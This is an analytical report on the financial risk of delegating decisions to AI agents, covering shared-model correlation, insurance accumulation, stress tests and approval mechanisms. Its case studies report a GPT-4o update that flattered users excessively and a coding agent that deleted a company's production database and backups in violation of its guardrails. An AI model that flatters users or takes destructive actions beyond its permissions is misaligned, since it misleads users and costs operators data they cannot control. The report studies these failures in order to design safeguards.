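Nagaraj and Lee simulated the cost of sharing a model across a fleet of customer-service agents. As in their simulation of single sessions, each agent has a 3% chance of being under attack. Attacks on agents that share a model have a latent correlation of 0.55. They calculated how much cover each agent needs at the 99% level. The figures include only losses that the firm has some chance of recovering, which excludes irreversible transfers.

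| Fleet | Cover needed per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 |

The expected loss is $59 per agent. If the agents are independent, quiet sessions for most offset attacks on a few, so the cover needed per agent falls toward that average as the fleet grows. If they share a model, attacks arrive together and the cover per agent stops falling. The whole fleet needs about $200,000 in cover if its agents share a model and $39,000 if they don't.

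The bad-year formula gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. With an attack rate of 3% and a latent correlation of 0.55, about 41% of agents are under attack in a one-in-100 bad period, or 13.6 times the usual share. The simulated cover of $782 is 13.3 times the expected loss. The result depends heavily on the correlation of 0.55, which Nagaraj and Lee chose. At 0.20, the value assumed earlier for refunds, about 17% of agents would be under attack, and the cover would be roughly $340 an agent before allowing for chance scatter.

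Nagaraj and Lee also write that a fleet on one model earns "zero diversification credit", which overstates their own result. An agent in the shared fleet needs 35% of the cover that a lone agent needs. It would need the full $2,245 only if attacks always hit every agent at once.

A shared model may also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a method that works on one agent can be used on all of them, so an attacker's potential gain grows with the number of agents while the effort of finding the method stays the same. They conclude that firms should limit their dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. But the simulation compares only complete independence with complete sharing, and a company that buys from two or three suppliers would fall somewhere in between.

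### How far spreading the work helps

Different models make many of the same errors, as the measurements of overlap showed, so adding a second model reduces risk less than it would if their errors were unrelated. The next table shows the estimated effect for refunds, with the refunds split equally among the models and the latent correlation within each model kept at 0.20. In the middle column, the models' common factors are unrelated, so a bad year for one model doesn't make a bad year for another more likely. In the last column, they have a correlation of 0.6.

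| Models sharing the refunds | Bad-year loss, unrelated factors | Bad-year loss, overlapping factors |
|---|---|---|
| One | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |
| Two | $3.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Unlimited | $0.2 million | $2.7 million |

When the models' factors overlap, adding a second model cuts the bad-year loss by about a fifth, and no number of models can cut it by half. Two refunds decided by different models still have a latent correlation of 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12, and adding more models doesn't reduce it. Putting 0.12 into the bad-year formula gives the $2.7 million.

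The 0.6 is Li and Hai's average for models from different families, but they measured whether models fail on the same question. No published study seems to measure whether different suppliers' models do badly in the same years, or how much any company has gained by splitting its work among them. The answer probably depends on the kind of fault. A bad update affects one supplier's model, so splitting the work evenly between two suppliers halves the damage. A badly worded refund policy could mislead every model that reads it.

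The overlap may also be growing. Ed Pocock, head of cyber security at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, argues that developers could make their models more alike by tuning them to the same narrow tests (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models agree on more of their errors.

Spreading the work lowers quality, because the company has to give some decisions to a weaker model. Suppose the second model gets 0.3% of refunds wrong instead of 0.2%. Giving it half the refunds adds $50,000 a year to the expected loss. The second model's bad years are also worse, so with the same overlap of 0.6, the split lowers the bad-year loss only from $4.7 million to about $4.4 million. The company would pay $50,000 every year to save about $300,000 in the worst year out of 1,000, which is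 a poor bargain unless it could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

Maintaining two models also takes more work. The company has to write and test instructions for both, replay old cases whenever either supplier releases an update, and check twice as many decisions to estimate each model's error rate as precisely as it could estimate a single model's. Each model also handles fewer cases, so if the total sample stays the same size, a fault in one model takes longer to appear.

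A cheaper use for the second model is to find faults sooner. The company could send every refund to the better model and a random 1% to the second model as well, then have staff review the cases where the models disagree. This sample of 27 refunds a day would quickly reveal a bad update that changed many decisions. As with replays of old cases, staff would still have to check some refunds on which the models agree.

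### What insurers call accumulation risk

Insurers face the same problem across their customers. An insurer can safely sell fire insurance to 10,000 shops in different towns because they won't all burn down in the same week. But if all 10,000 use the same AI model, one fault in the model could lead to 10,000 claims. Insurers call this *accumulation risk*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

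Gallagher Re raised the same concern in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a 2026 white paper by Hill and Pocock, written with MIT and the insurance start-up Testudo. A hurricane damages one region over a few days, so insurers can limit how many buildings they cover there. According to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the white paper warns that a flaw in a widely used model isn't confined to one place or period, which makes the total loss hard to estimate with existing methods.

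Trout and colleagues judge accumulation risk from AI to be "currently low or manageable through exclusions", because most AI systems still do narrow jobs and few companies are insured against AI losses. They expect this to change quickly as businesses give AI more consequential work, and they estimate that three suppliers already hold more than 80% of the business market for models. Their suggested formula for a premium multiplies the expected loss by several factors, including an extra charge for accumulation, but they don't say how large that charge should be. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in showing that the risk is insurable, but the paper also lists in detail how many losses could occur together.

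For now, insurers mostly control the risk by refusing to cover it. According to CSIS, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses from business policies by April 2026, and more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Specialist policies cover AI losses but pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

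Those limits would be enough for the invented company, but the policy's wording could still leave it exposed. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the supplier's underlying model. That would remove cover for a bad update that spoils refunds and contracts together, which is the loss that concentration makes most dangerous. The supplier is unlikely to cover that loss either. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under those terms, a company that pays $200,000 a year for its model could recover at most that much of an $8.2 million loss. So the company should set its cap by what it can afford to lose, unless its insurer has agreed in writing to cover a fault in the supplier's model.

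Estimates of how much a shared failure could cost are scarce and rough. Rosanes reports that an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 caused losses of between $5 billion and $15 billion, but attributes the range to "industry assessments" and gives no method. The figure also measures the cost of a service that stopped working, whereas a model that gives wrong answers may keep running for weeks before anyone notices. Trout and colleagues call for risk modellers to build AI scenarios with estimates of the largest probable loss, as they already do for cyberattacks. They add that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents depends on the same suppliers, cloud services or data sources, so insurers lack the figures they need to set their own cap.

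### When every company makes the same choice

A company that stays within its own cap may still increase the risk to others. Suppose a hundred retailers each use a different model, and then all of them split their refunds between the same two suppliers. Each retailer now relies less on any one model, but a fault at either supplier affects all hundred at once. An insurer that covers all the retailers is worse off than before.

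Financial regulators worry about this pattern among banks. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, written for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, compared eleven existing features of AI with five sources of financial crises, such as common exposures and excessive debt. They judged that the uniformity of models could worsen four of the five, but didn't measure the size of any effect. If many banks rely on the same model, one flaw or corrupt data update could make them fail together, and bad news may lead them all to sell at once. They also point out that finance was uniform before AI, with four suppliers holding more than half the market for risk-management software.

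They also warn that changing AI suppliers is expensive, which makes it harder to apply the exemption that banks can claim for connected borrowers. A company might argue that refunds and contracts needn't count as one exposure because it could move either to another supplier in time. To make that argument honestly, it would need to have already tested the replacement on its own cases, and the other supplier would need enough capacity on a day when thousands of other customers are also trying to switch.

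## What would a stress test of delegated decisions look like?

A cap limits the loss from one failure, but it doesn't help a company decide which failures to prepare for. Banks use stress tests for that. Risk managers assume a bad event has happened and calculate how much the bank would lose, without having to estimate how likely the event is.

The simplest version is a sensitivity test, in which managers change only one input. They might raise the default rate on mortgages from 1% to 3% and see how losses change. In a scenario test, they describe an event and change every input it would affect. For example, a deep recession would raise defaults in the same year that it lowered the price of the houses that secure the loans.

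In a reverse stress test, managers start with a loss the bank could not accept and search for events that would cause it. This makes it harder for them to choose only events the bank would survive. In December 2025 the European Central Bank announced a reverse stress test on geopolitical risk for all 110 banks it supervises directly, according to FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*.

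### A misread refund policy

A stress test could assume that the retailer's model keeps refunding sale items in cash after the policy has changed to store credit, that sale items make up one return in ten, and that nobody stops the fault for 30 days.

loss = decisions per day × days until somebody stops the fault × share misread × loss per error

loss = 2,740 × 30 × 0.1 × $100 = about $0.8 million

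The model makes about 8,200 wrong refunds in a month, four times the usual number for a year. The $100 is probably a little high here, since store credit would also have cost the company something. A company that can afford to lose $20 million would easily survive this loss.

The company can use the bad-year formula to estimate how often such a year would occur, but it has to supply a latent correlation. Together with the 2,000 ordinary errors, the misread policy would push the year's error rate to about 1%. A year at least that bad comes about once in 28 years if the latent correlation is 0.20, and about once in 50,000 years if it is 0.02. A few years of records aren't enough to determine which correlation is right, but the $0.8 million figure doesn't depend on it.

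The main reason to use scenarios is that they can be run even when nobody can estimate probabilities. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argues in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for AI particularly because its future capabilities and adoption are so uncertain.

Scenarios and risk measures are closely related. Artzner and colleagues, whose four conditions define a coherent measure of risk, proved that every coherent measure equals the highest average loss across some set of scenarios, where each scenario is a full set of probabilities for what might happen. For expected shortfall at 97.5%, the set contains every scenario that makes no outcome more than 40 times as likely as the company's own model does. A company that runs five scenarios and reports the worst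 loss is therefore also using a coherent measure, but with a much smaller set.

A test this simple doesn't show whether the company has described a bad year or a fairly ordinary one, so the company can't compare $0.8 million with a yearly budget. The test can also leave out the event that actually happens. One partial remedy is to copy events that have already happened somewhere. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, bases its four AI scenarios on real episodes, including the 2010 "flash crash" in US share prices and the worldwide computer outage that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024.

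### Three faults that happened

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Level 27 Chambers, a group of Australian barristers. The scheme relied on *income averaging*. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then honestly claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits while reporting nothing. The government would then demand money back.

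The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. Zhang's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn* (2020) gives an earlier count of 470,000 debt notices.

The fault lasted more than four years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going for almost three more years. The delay in the loss formula therefore has to run until somebody with the authority to stop the fault does so. A company that measures only how fast its staff notice errors will underestimate the delay.

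The cost depends on what one counts. The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, which matches the sum of the unlawful debts, a 2020 settlement of A$112 million and a further A$548.5 million that a judge approved in June 2026. But people never paid about A$1 billion of those debts, and the government had no right to the rest. The New Daily (2023) puts the money wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million. Besides refunding that money, the government owes about A$660 million under the two settlements, or roughly A$1,400 per notice. None of these figures includes the harm to the people who received the notices, some of whom took their own lives.

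OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days. By the company's account, it began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was flattering users too much. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI traced the fault to several changes in training, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The usual pre-release tests had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery.

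About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the number of answers affected or a cost, so this case is useful mainly for its timing. A company shouldn't expect to match the three days to detection, which was fast because flattery is easy to see and so many people were using the model. A refund model that starts applying one clause differently after an update won't attract as much attention. Many suppliers let business customers stay on a dated version of a model, so a company can at least replay old cases on the new version before it switches.

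Zillow's home-buying business, Zillow Offers, relied on an algorithm to forecast what each house would sell for some months later. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes, up from 3,805 the quarter before, as growth in house prices was slowing. It stopped signing new contracts on 18 October. On 2 November it told shareholders that it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get back, and that it would close the business. The $304 million write-down, which the Guy Carpenter paper cites, is about $31,000 per home if spread over that quarter's purchases. Even though it had stopped signing contracts, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on homes it was still going to buy.

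Two details of the Zillow case matter for a stress test. First, a buyer that bids too high also buys more homes, because owners accept generous offers and turn down low ones, so the number of decisions grows with the error. A refund model that pays cash by mistake could likewise attract more requests once customers find out. Second, Zillow's chief executive said the forecasts had been wrong in both directions at different times. Earlier in the year, homes had sold for more than the model expected, so the error might have looked small when averaged over a long enough period.

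GPT-4o is the only language model among the three. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and Zillow used a forecasting model whose results its staff helped apply. The last row of the table applies each delay to the invented company, assuming one refund in ten is still misread.

| | Robodebt | GPT-4o update | Zillow Offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 470,000 debt notices | Unknown | 9,680 homes in one quarter |
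| Common cause | Income averaging | Changes in training | Price forecasts too high in a slowing market |
| Time until the fault stopped | 52 months | 5 days | About 3.5 months |
| Cost | About A$660 million beyond returning the money | Unknown | $304 million, and up to $265 million more expected |
| Language model | No | Yes | No |
| Refund loss for the same delay | $43 million | $0.14 million | $3.0 million |

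The delays differ by a factor of about 300, and so do the refund losses. No other input in the formula could plausibly vary as much.

Robodebt probably lasted so long partly because its errors brought in money, so they didn't show up as losses in the government's accounts. The same could happen at the invented company if its model wrongly refused refunds instead of wrongly paying them. Refusing 8,200 refunds of $125 each would leave the company about $1 million better off until customers complained or sued. The Australian government repaid what it had taken and agreed to pay about 88 cents more per dollar. At that ratio, the company would lose about $0.9 million, slightly more than in the original scenario, and it might discover the fault much later. The comparison is rough, since a refused refund does far less harm than a false welfare debt.

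### Changing one number at a time

The loss formula multiplies four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss. A sensitivity test is therefore useful only for seeing how far each number could reasonably move. The ranges below are invented.

| Input | Scenario | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days until the fault stops | 30 | 7 days: $0.19 million | 120 days: $3.3 million |
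| Share misread | 10% | 2%: $0.16 million | 50%: $4.1 million |
| Loss per error | $100 | $50: $0.41 million | $280: $2.3 million |
| Requests per day | 2,740 | 2,000: $0.60 million | 5,480: $1.6 million |

The worse case for requests is that they double, as they might after Christmas. The $280 comes from the earlier example in which fraudsters exploit a fault.

Changing one number at a time can give combinations that could not occur. If half of all refunds were wrong, staff would notice in less than 30 days. Even if only one in ten were wrong, staff running the daily checks proposed in the last section would have a 99.8% chance of catching the fault on the first day, by which time it would have cost about $27,000.

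So the original scenario only makes sense if the checks fail as well. That could easily happen. If the staff who check refunds use the same out-of-date policy summary as the model, they will mark every cash payment as correct, however many they look at. Whoever writes a scenario should have to explain why nobody stops the fault sooner. If they can't, the scenario is too pessimistic for that company, and the money would be better spent looking for a fault the checks would miss.

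### Working back from $5 million

The reverse test starts with a loss of $5 million, the most the invented company could have at risk on one model under the banks' 25% cap. At $100 each, that is 50,000 wrong refunds, or a little over 18 days of the model getting every decision wrong. Any share of wrong decisions and delay that multiply to 18.25 days give the same loss.

| Share of refunds misread | Days until the loss reaches $5 million |
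|---|---|
| 100% | 18 |
| 61% | 30 |
| 25% | 73 |
| 10% | 183 |
| 2% | 913 |

If the fault were stopped after 30 days, the model would have to misread 61% of requests, which customers and the finance department would surely notice. If the model misread one request in ten, the fault would have to last six months. That is more believable, given how long Robodebt continued despite criticism, but the daily checks would have to fail for the whole period. To guard against this, the company could have someone who did not write the policy summary compare it with the real policy every three months. A fault affecting one request in ten would then cost no more than about $2.5 million.

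A reverse test should also look for very different ways the same loss could happen. The company's payment software blocks refunds above $20,000, which the section on rare losses treated as a sufficient defence against accidental overpayments. But 250 refunds of $20,000 also add up to $5 million, and 250 requests are only 9% of a normal day's total. Accidents are unlikely to produce that many, though fraudsters who had found a way to make the model pay the maximum could do so overnight.

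Nagaraj and Lee make the same distinction between accidents and attacks. In their framework, a bad update is a shock that hits all the agents on a shared model at a time nobody chose, so the common-factor calculations still apply. An attacker can choose the timing, target and size, and will pick the most profitable combination. For attacks, the company needs a second limit, on the total refunds paid in a day. If refunds normally come to about $340,000 a day, software that stopped all payments at $700,000 would keep a single night's fraud well below $5 million.

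Supplier contracts are a third route to a $5 million loss, and perhaps the most worrying. It would take 125 bad contracts at $40,000 each, or a quarter of the year's contracts. Misreading one type of clause could be enough, for instance if the model accepts terms that let suppliers raise prices without limit and a quarter of suppliers ask for such terms. The company might not find out until renewal. The bad-year formula gave contracts a loss of only $0.7 million in the worst year out of 1,000, because it assumed that misunderstandings rarely affect many contracts at once.

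Finally, the same bad update could cause errors in both refunds and contracts. Together they put about $329,000 a day at risk, so a model that got everything wrong would cost $5 million in 15 days, instead of 18 for refunds alone. The difference is small because refunds make up five-sixths of the daily total.

### Britain's debate over AI stress tests

Companies can run these calculations privately, but a fault that hits many of them at once is a matter for regulators. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January by Parliament's Treasury Committee, urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests that would prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she did not feel confident that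 the financial system was prepared for a major AI-related incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). The committee can recommend these tests but has no power to impose legal obligations, as the law firm HFW points out.

In the Bank's reply, a letter of 1 April, Breeden rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She agreed that stress tests would be useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead add AI scenarios to its existing stress tests, including its cyber and operational tests, and work with other central banks to use simulations to study whether AI trading agents tend to act alike. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use AI. Breeden justified not hurrying by citing evidence which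 suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, although she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

The simulations began to take shape in June, when the Bank for International Settlements announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank. Researchers will put portfolio managers built on language models into a simulated market, alongside others that follow fixed rules, and study what makes their decisions more or less alike. Of the British efforts, this comes closest to measuring an error correlation, though it will compare investment choices rather than mistakes.

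By October the Bank was also considering turmoil caused by AI as the subject of its next system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how banks, insurers and investors would react to the same shock. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) quotes people familiar with the matter who said the Bank had not decided. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but a bank could suffer from that fall without using AI to make decisions.

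The Bank of England made the firmest commitment in late November. It will include a frontier-AI scenario in its 2027 test of how financial firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It has also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. The 2026 test concerns the failure of a cloud provider, and firms take part voluntarily. Its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page.

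Most of this work concerns attacks, outages and falling markets. An outage is like a misread refund policy in that one supplier's fault affects many firms together, but firms notice an outage at once. The Bank does recognise that harm can arise without a breakdown. Its Financial Policy Committee warned in November that many agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that this could happen even if each system does what its owner intended.

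Few banks may have delegated enough decisions yet to make such a test urgent. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms answering the full questionnaire used agents that act within set limits, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The Financial Policy Committee considers agents' role in the most important parts of the financial system limited. But the survey figures don't show how many decisions these agents make or whose models they use.

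A regulator could fill that gap with a fairly simple stress test. BIS's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks* distinguishes tests of single firms from tests of the whole system, and a test of delegated decisions would need elements of both. Each firm would report the four numbers in the refund formula for every large class of decisions, along with the model and supplier behind it. The regulator would then choose one supplier, assume that its model misapplies a common rule, such as how to count a borrower's irregular income, and add up the losses across all the firms that use it. Firms would also have to explain how they would discover the fault and how long they would take to stop it, though Robodebt suggests that regulators should trust these answers least.

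## Can different kinds of harm be added together?

Every loss so far has been a sum of money, so the invented company could add up its losses on refunds and contracts and compare the total with what it can afford. Suppose it now gives its model a third class of decisions, the deletion of customer records. The model decides which accounts are duplicates, which have expired and which customers have really asked the company to erase their data. It makes 20,000 of these decisions a year and gets 0.05% wrong, so in an average year about ten customers lose records that the company should have kept. These records are lost permanently and have no agreed monetary value.

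The expected loss of the whole book is now $400,000 plus ten times the price of a record. The table shows the results for three prices. Its bad-year column assumes a latent correlation of 0.20, the same as for refunds. Under that assumption, there are about 330 wrong deletions in the worst year out of 1,000.

| Price of a wrongly deleted record | Expected loss | Bad-year loss | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
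| $1,000 | $10,000 | $0.33 million | $20 million |
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $3.3 million | $200 million |
| $50,000 | $500,000 | $16 million | $1 billion |
| *Refunds, for comparison* | $200,000 | $4.7 million | $100 million |

If a deleted record is priced at $1,000, refunds are riskier than deletions by every measure. At $50,000, deletions are riskier by every measure, and at $10,000 the answer depends on the measure. Someone has to choose the price, and different people would count different losses. An accountant might count the hour a clerk spends rebuilding the account from old emails, while a customer who needed the purchase history for a warranty claim would count the value of that claim.

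### Why bank capital has no counterpart

A bank holds capital to cover the losses of a bad year. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company using AI agents can't do the same, because capital works only if all the losses can be measured in the same unit, one reserve can absorb any of them, and money can compensate for them afterwards.

They describe a session in which an agent leaks credentials, sends money to the wrong place and breaks a compliance rule. They write that these harms have no common unit because no defensible exchange rate converts a leaked record into dollars or compliance breaches, and that choosing a rate anyway "hides a value judgement inside a constant".

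A company can't pool its safeguards as a bank pools its capital. A dollar of capital can cover losses on mortgages or credit cards, but a company can't use spare reviewers in place of backups. Safeguards also have diminishing returns, while a dollar of capital always absorbs a dollar of loss. In one simulation, adding a unit of review capacity cut the 99% value at risk by $4,056 when there was almost no review and by $589 when there was already plenty.

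Their third argument is that some harms are irreversible. Holding a reserve against a database leak doesn't undo the leak. This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it covers less than they suggest. The irreversible harm in their simulation is a bank transfer, typically of around $80,000. Capital can absorb that loss, just as it absorbs the part of a bad loan that a bank never recovers. The invented company could also hold a reserve against the costs of wrongly deleting a customer's record, such as compensation and lost customers. That reserve would keep the company solvent, but it would not restore the record or help anyone else outside the company whose harm money can't repair.

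### A limit for each kind of harm

Nagaraj and Lee propose limiting each kind of harm separately instead of adding them together. They limit each kind's expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst outcomes, and cap the probability of irreversible events. For their simulated customer-service agent, they set limits of $2,500 for financial harm, 6 on an index of data exposure and 6 on an index of compliance breaches, and capped irreversible events at one in 1,000 sessions. They suggest that the finance department should own the financial limit, the privacy or security office the data limit, and the compliance department the compliance limit. In their view, only the board, the lawyers or a regulator should set the cap on irreversible events.

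The answer is then the set of safeguard mixes that meet every limit, from which a company would pick the cheapest. Nagaraj and Lee tried every mix of two safeguards, review capacity and the ability to undo actions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. About 53% of the mixes met all the limits. With less than about one unit of review, no level of the ability to undo actions was enough, because irreversible transfers can't be undone. When they made the attacker 1.5 times as strong, the acceptable share fell to 38%. Both shares use value at risk for the financial limit, and no mix passed when they used expected shortfall instead.

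The invented company could apply the same idea without putting a dollar value on a record. Suppose it limits expected shortfall for the worst year in 1,000 to $8 million for refunds and contracts together, and to 100 wrong deletions. If the bad years coincide, refunds and contracts come to about $7.2 million, which is within the limit. Wrong deletions come to about 480, nearly five times the limit. The manager learns that deletions need work and that no improvement in refunds will make up for them.

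Even a low ceiling on the probability of harm per session can allow many harmful events when there are many sessions. In the simulation, review alone could not reduce the chance of an irreversible transfer below about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 irreversible transfers, and the ceiling of one in 1,000 would have allowed 1,000. The invented company's wrong deletions, at 5 in 10,000 decisions, would also meet that ceiling. The company should set its ceiling as a number per year. If it will accept one wrong deletion a year, its error rate has to fall tenfold, to one in 20,000 decisions.

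Showing that a model meets such a strict limit takes a lot of evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes that an organisation choose a separate error tolerance for each kind of action. An agent may act without approval only after enough consecutive approvals, and a single rejection resets the count to zero. An agent whose error rate equals the tolerance needs an average of 202 approvals in total to qualify for editing documentation and 965 for changing business logic. Those figures are consistent with tolerances of about 10% and 2%. At a tolerance of one in 20,000, the same formula gives an average of 380,000 approvals, or 19 years of the company's deletions. According to the paper, the calculation for rare actions is best read as a record of what nobody can responsibly automate.

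### Must a company prevent irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee prove that the only way to satisfy a limit on irreversible harm is to make the harmful action impossible, for instance by never giving the agent permission to send money to outside accounts.

The proof is that review and undoing can at best eliminate recoverable losses, which leaves the irreversible ones. In the paper's example, irreversible transfers of at least $50,000 occur in about 0.59% of sessions. The $2,500 limit applies to the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions. About 59% of those would contain such a transfer, so the average must be at least about $30,000. With the simulated transfer sizes, it was about $148,000.

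But Nagaraj and Lee assume that review can't stop an irreversible transfer, which is true only if the review happens afterwards. A person can stop the transfer if the agent has to wait for their approval before acting, which is already a standard product feature. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can pause for a user to confirm an action, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Nagaraj and Lee's own simulation also contradicts this assumption, because its reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine.

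They admit this limitation and say that if review blocks some share of irreversible actions, the minimum loss in their theorem falls by the same share. They also count it as prevention to send an irreversible action down a separate path "with its own authorisation". If a person's approval counts as prevention, the theorem means only that a company has to stop an irreversible action before it happens, which is true by definition.

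The approval would have to stop more than 98% of the irreversible transfers to bring $148,000 down to $2,500.

### How reliable is approval before the act?

People fall well short of 98%. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied actions proposed by an AI agent. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file, a request that looked fine unless the reviewer knew that the agent had built the file from the raw invoices.

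| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

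Extra information clearly helped. It is less certain that the last step did, since after adjustment the fourth screen could plausibly have been anywhere from 20 points better than the third to 4 points worse.

If the company's staff approved deletions this way, using the best screen, they would spend about 184 hours a year on it, stop about 7.6 of the ten wrong deletions, and refuse about 2,800 legitimate ones. In practice they would probably catch fewer errors, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, while the staff would see a wrong deletion about once every five weeks, among some 2,000 correct ones.

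People also stop reading approval requests when they keep coming. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, a guard that asks five times a day protects better than one that asks 500 times, but the paper didn't test this on people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they are still watching, but they can't interrupt in time to stop an action that takes effect immediately.

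A better plan is to ask people to approve only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified each action without seeing the steps around it. Still, it suggests that a company using this plan would interrupt its staff about a hundredth as often as one that required approval for every action.

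Software can check actions too. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It blocks any action that would break the user's instructions, and any action it lacks the evidence to judge. For one agent, the monitor cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. This 88% reduction is larger than the volunteers achieved but still short of 98%.

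### Making the harm reversible

Whether a deletion is reversible depends on the systems around the model. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent afterwards wrote that deleting a database volume was the most destructive and irreversible action possible. But Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* reports that PocketOS got its data back two days later.

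DataTalks.Club, a course website, had a similar accident and recovered its data within 24 hours. Its owner then added more backups, daily tests of those backups, and protection against deletion, but did not change the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

The PocketOS case also shows a limit of the loan-book approach. The bad-year formula describes how many decisions go wrong, but here a single decision put the whole company's data at risk. The invented company can sensibly treat its 20,000 small deletions as a class only if the model can't delete the whole database at once. The company could give the model a tool that removes one record at a time and hides each record for 60 days before erasing it. Anyone who complained within 60 days would get the record back, and a clerk could usually fix a wrong deletion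 in a few minutes. This seems better than spending 184 hours on approvals. The company could still require approval for the few deletions that can't wait. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly suggests extra confirmation for actions whose consequences are hard to recover from.

### The case for a price

Some harms will remain irreversible, and refusing to put a monetary value on them has its own risks. Insurers pay out for lost limbs, courts award damages for distress, and governments put a value on reducing the risk of death when they assess regulations. The EU's new product liability directive also entitles people to compensation for destroyed or corrupted data that they don't use for professional purposes, according to the European Parliament. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* explains that the rules cover AI products and protect individuals,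 not companies. European courts may therefore have to decide what a customer's lost records are worth, whether or not a company has already valued them.

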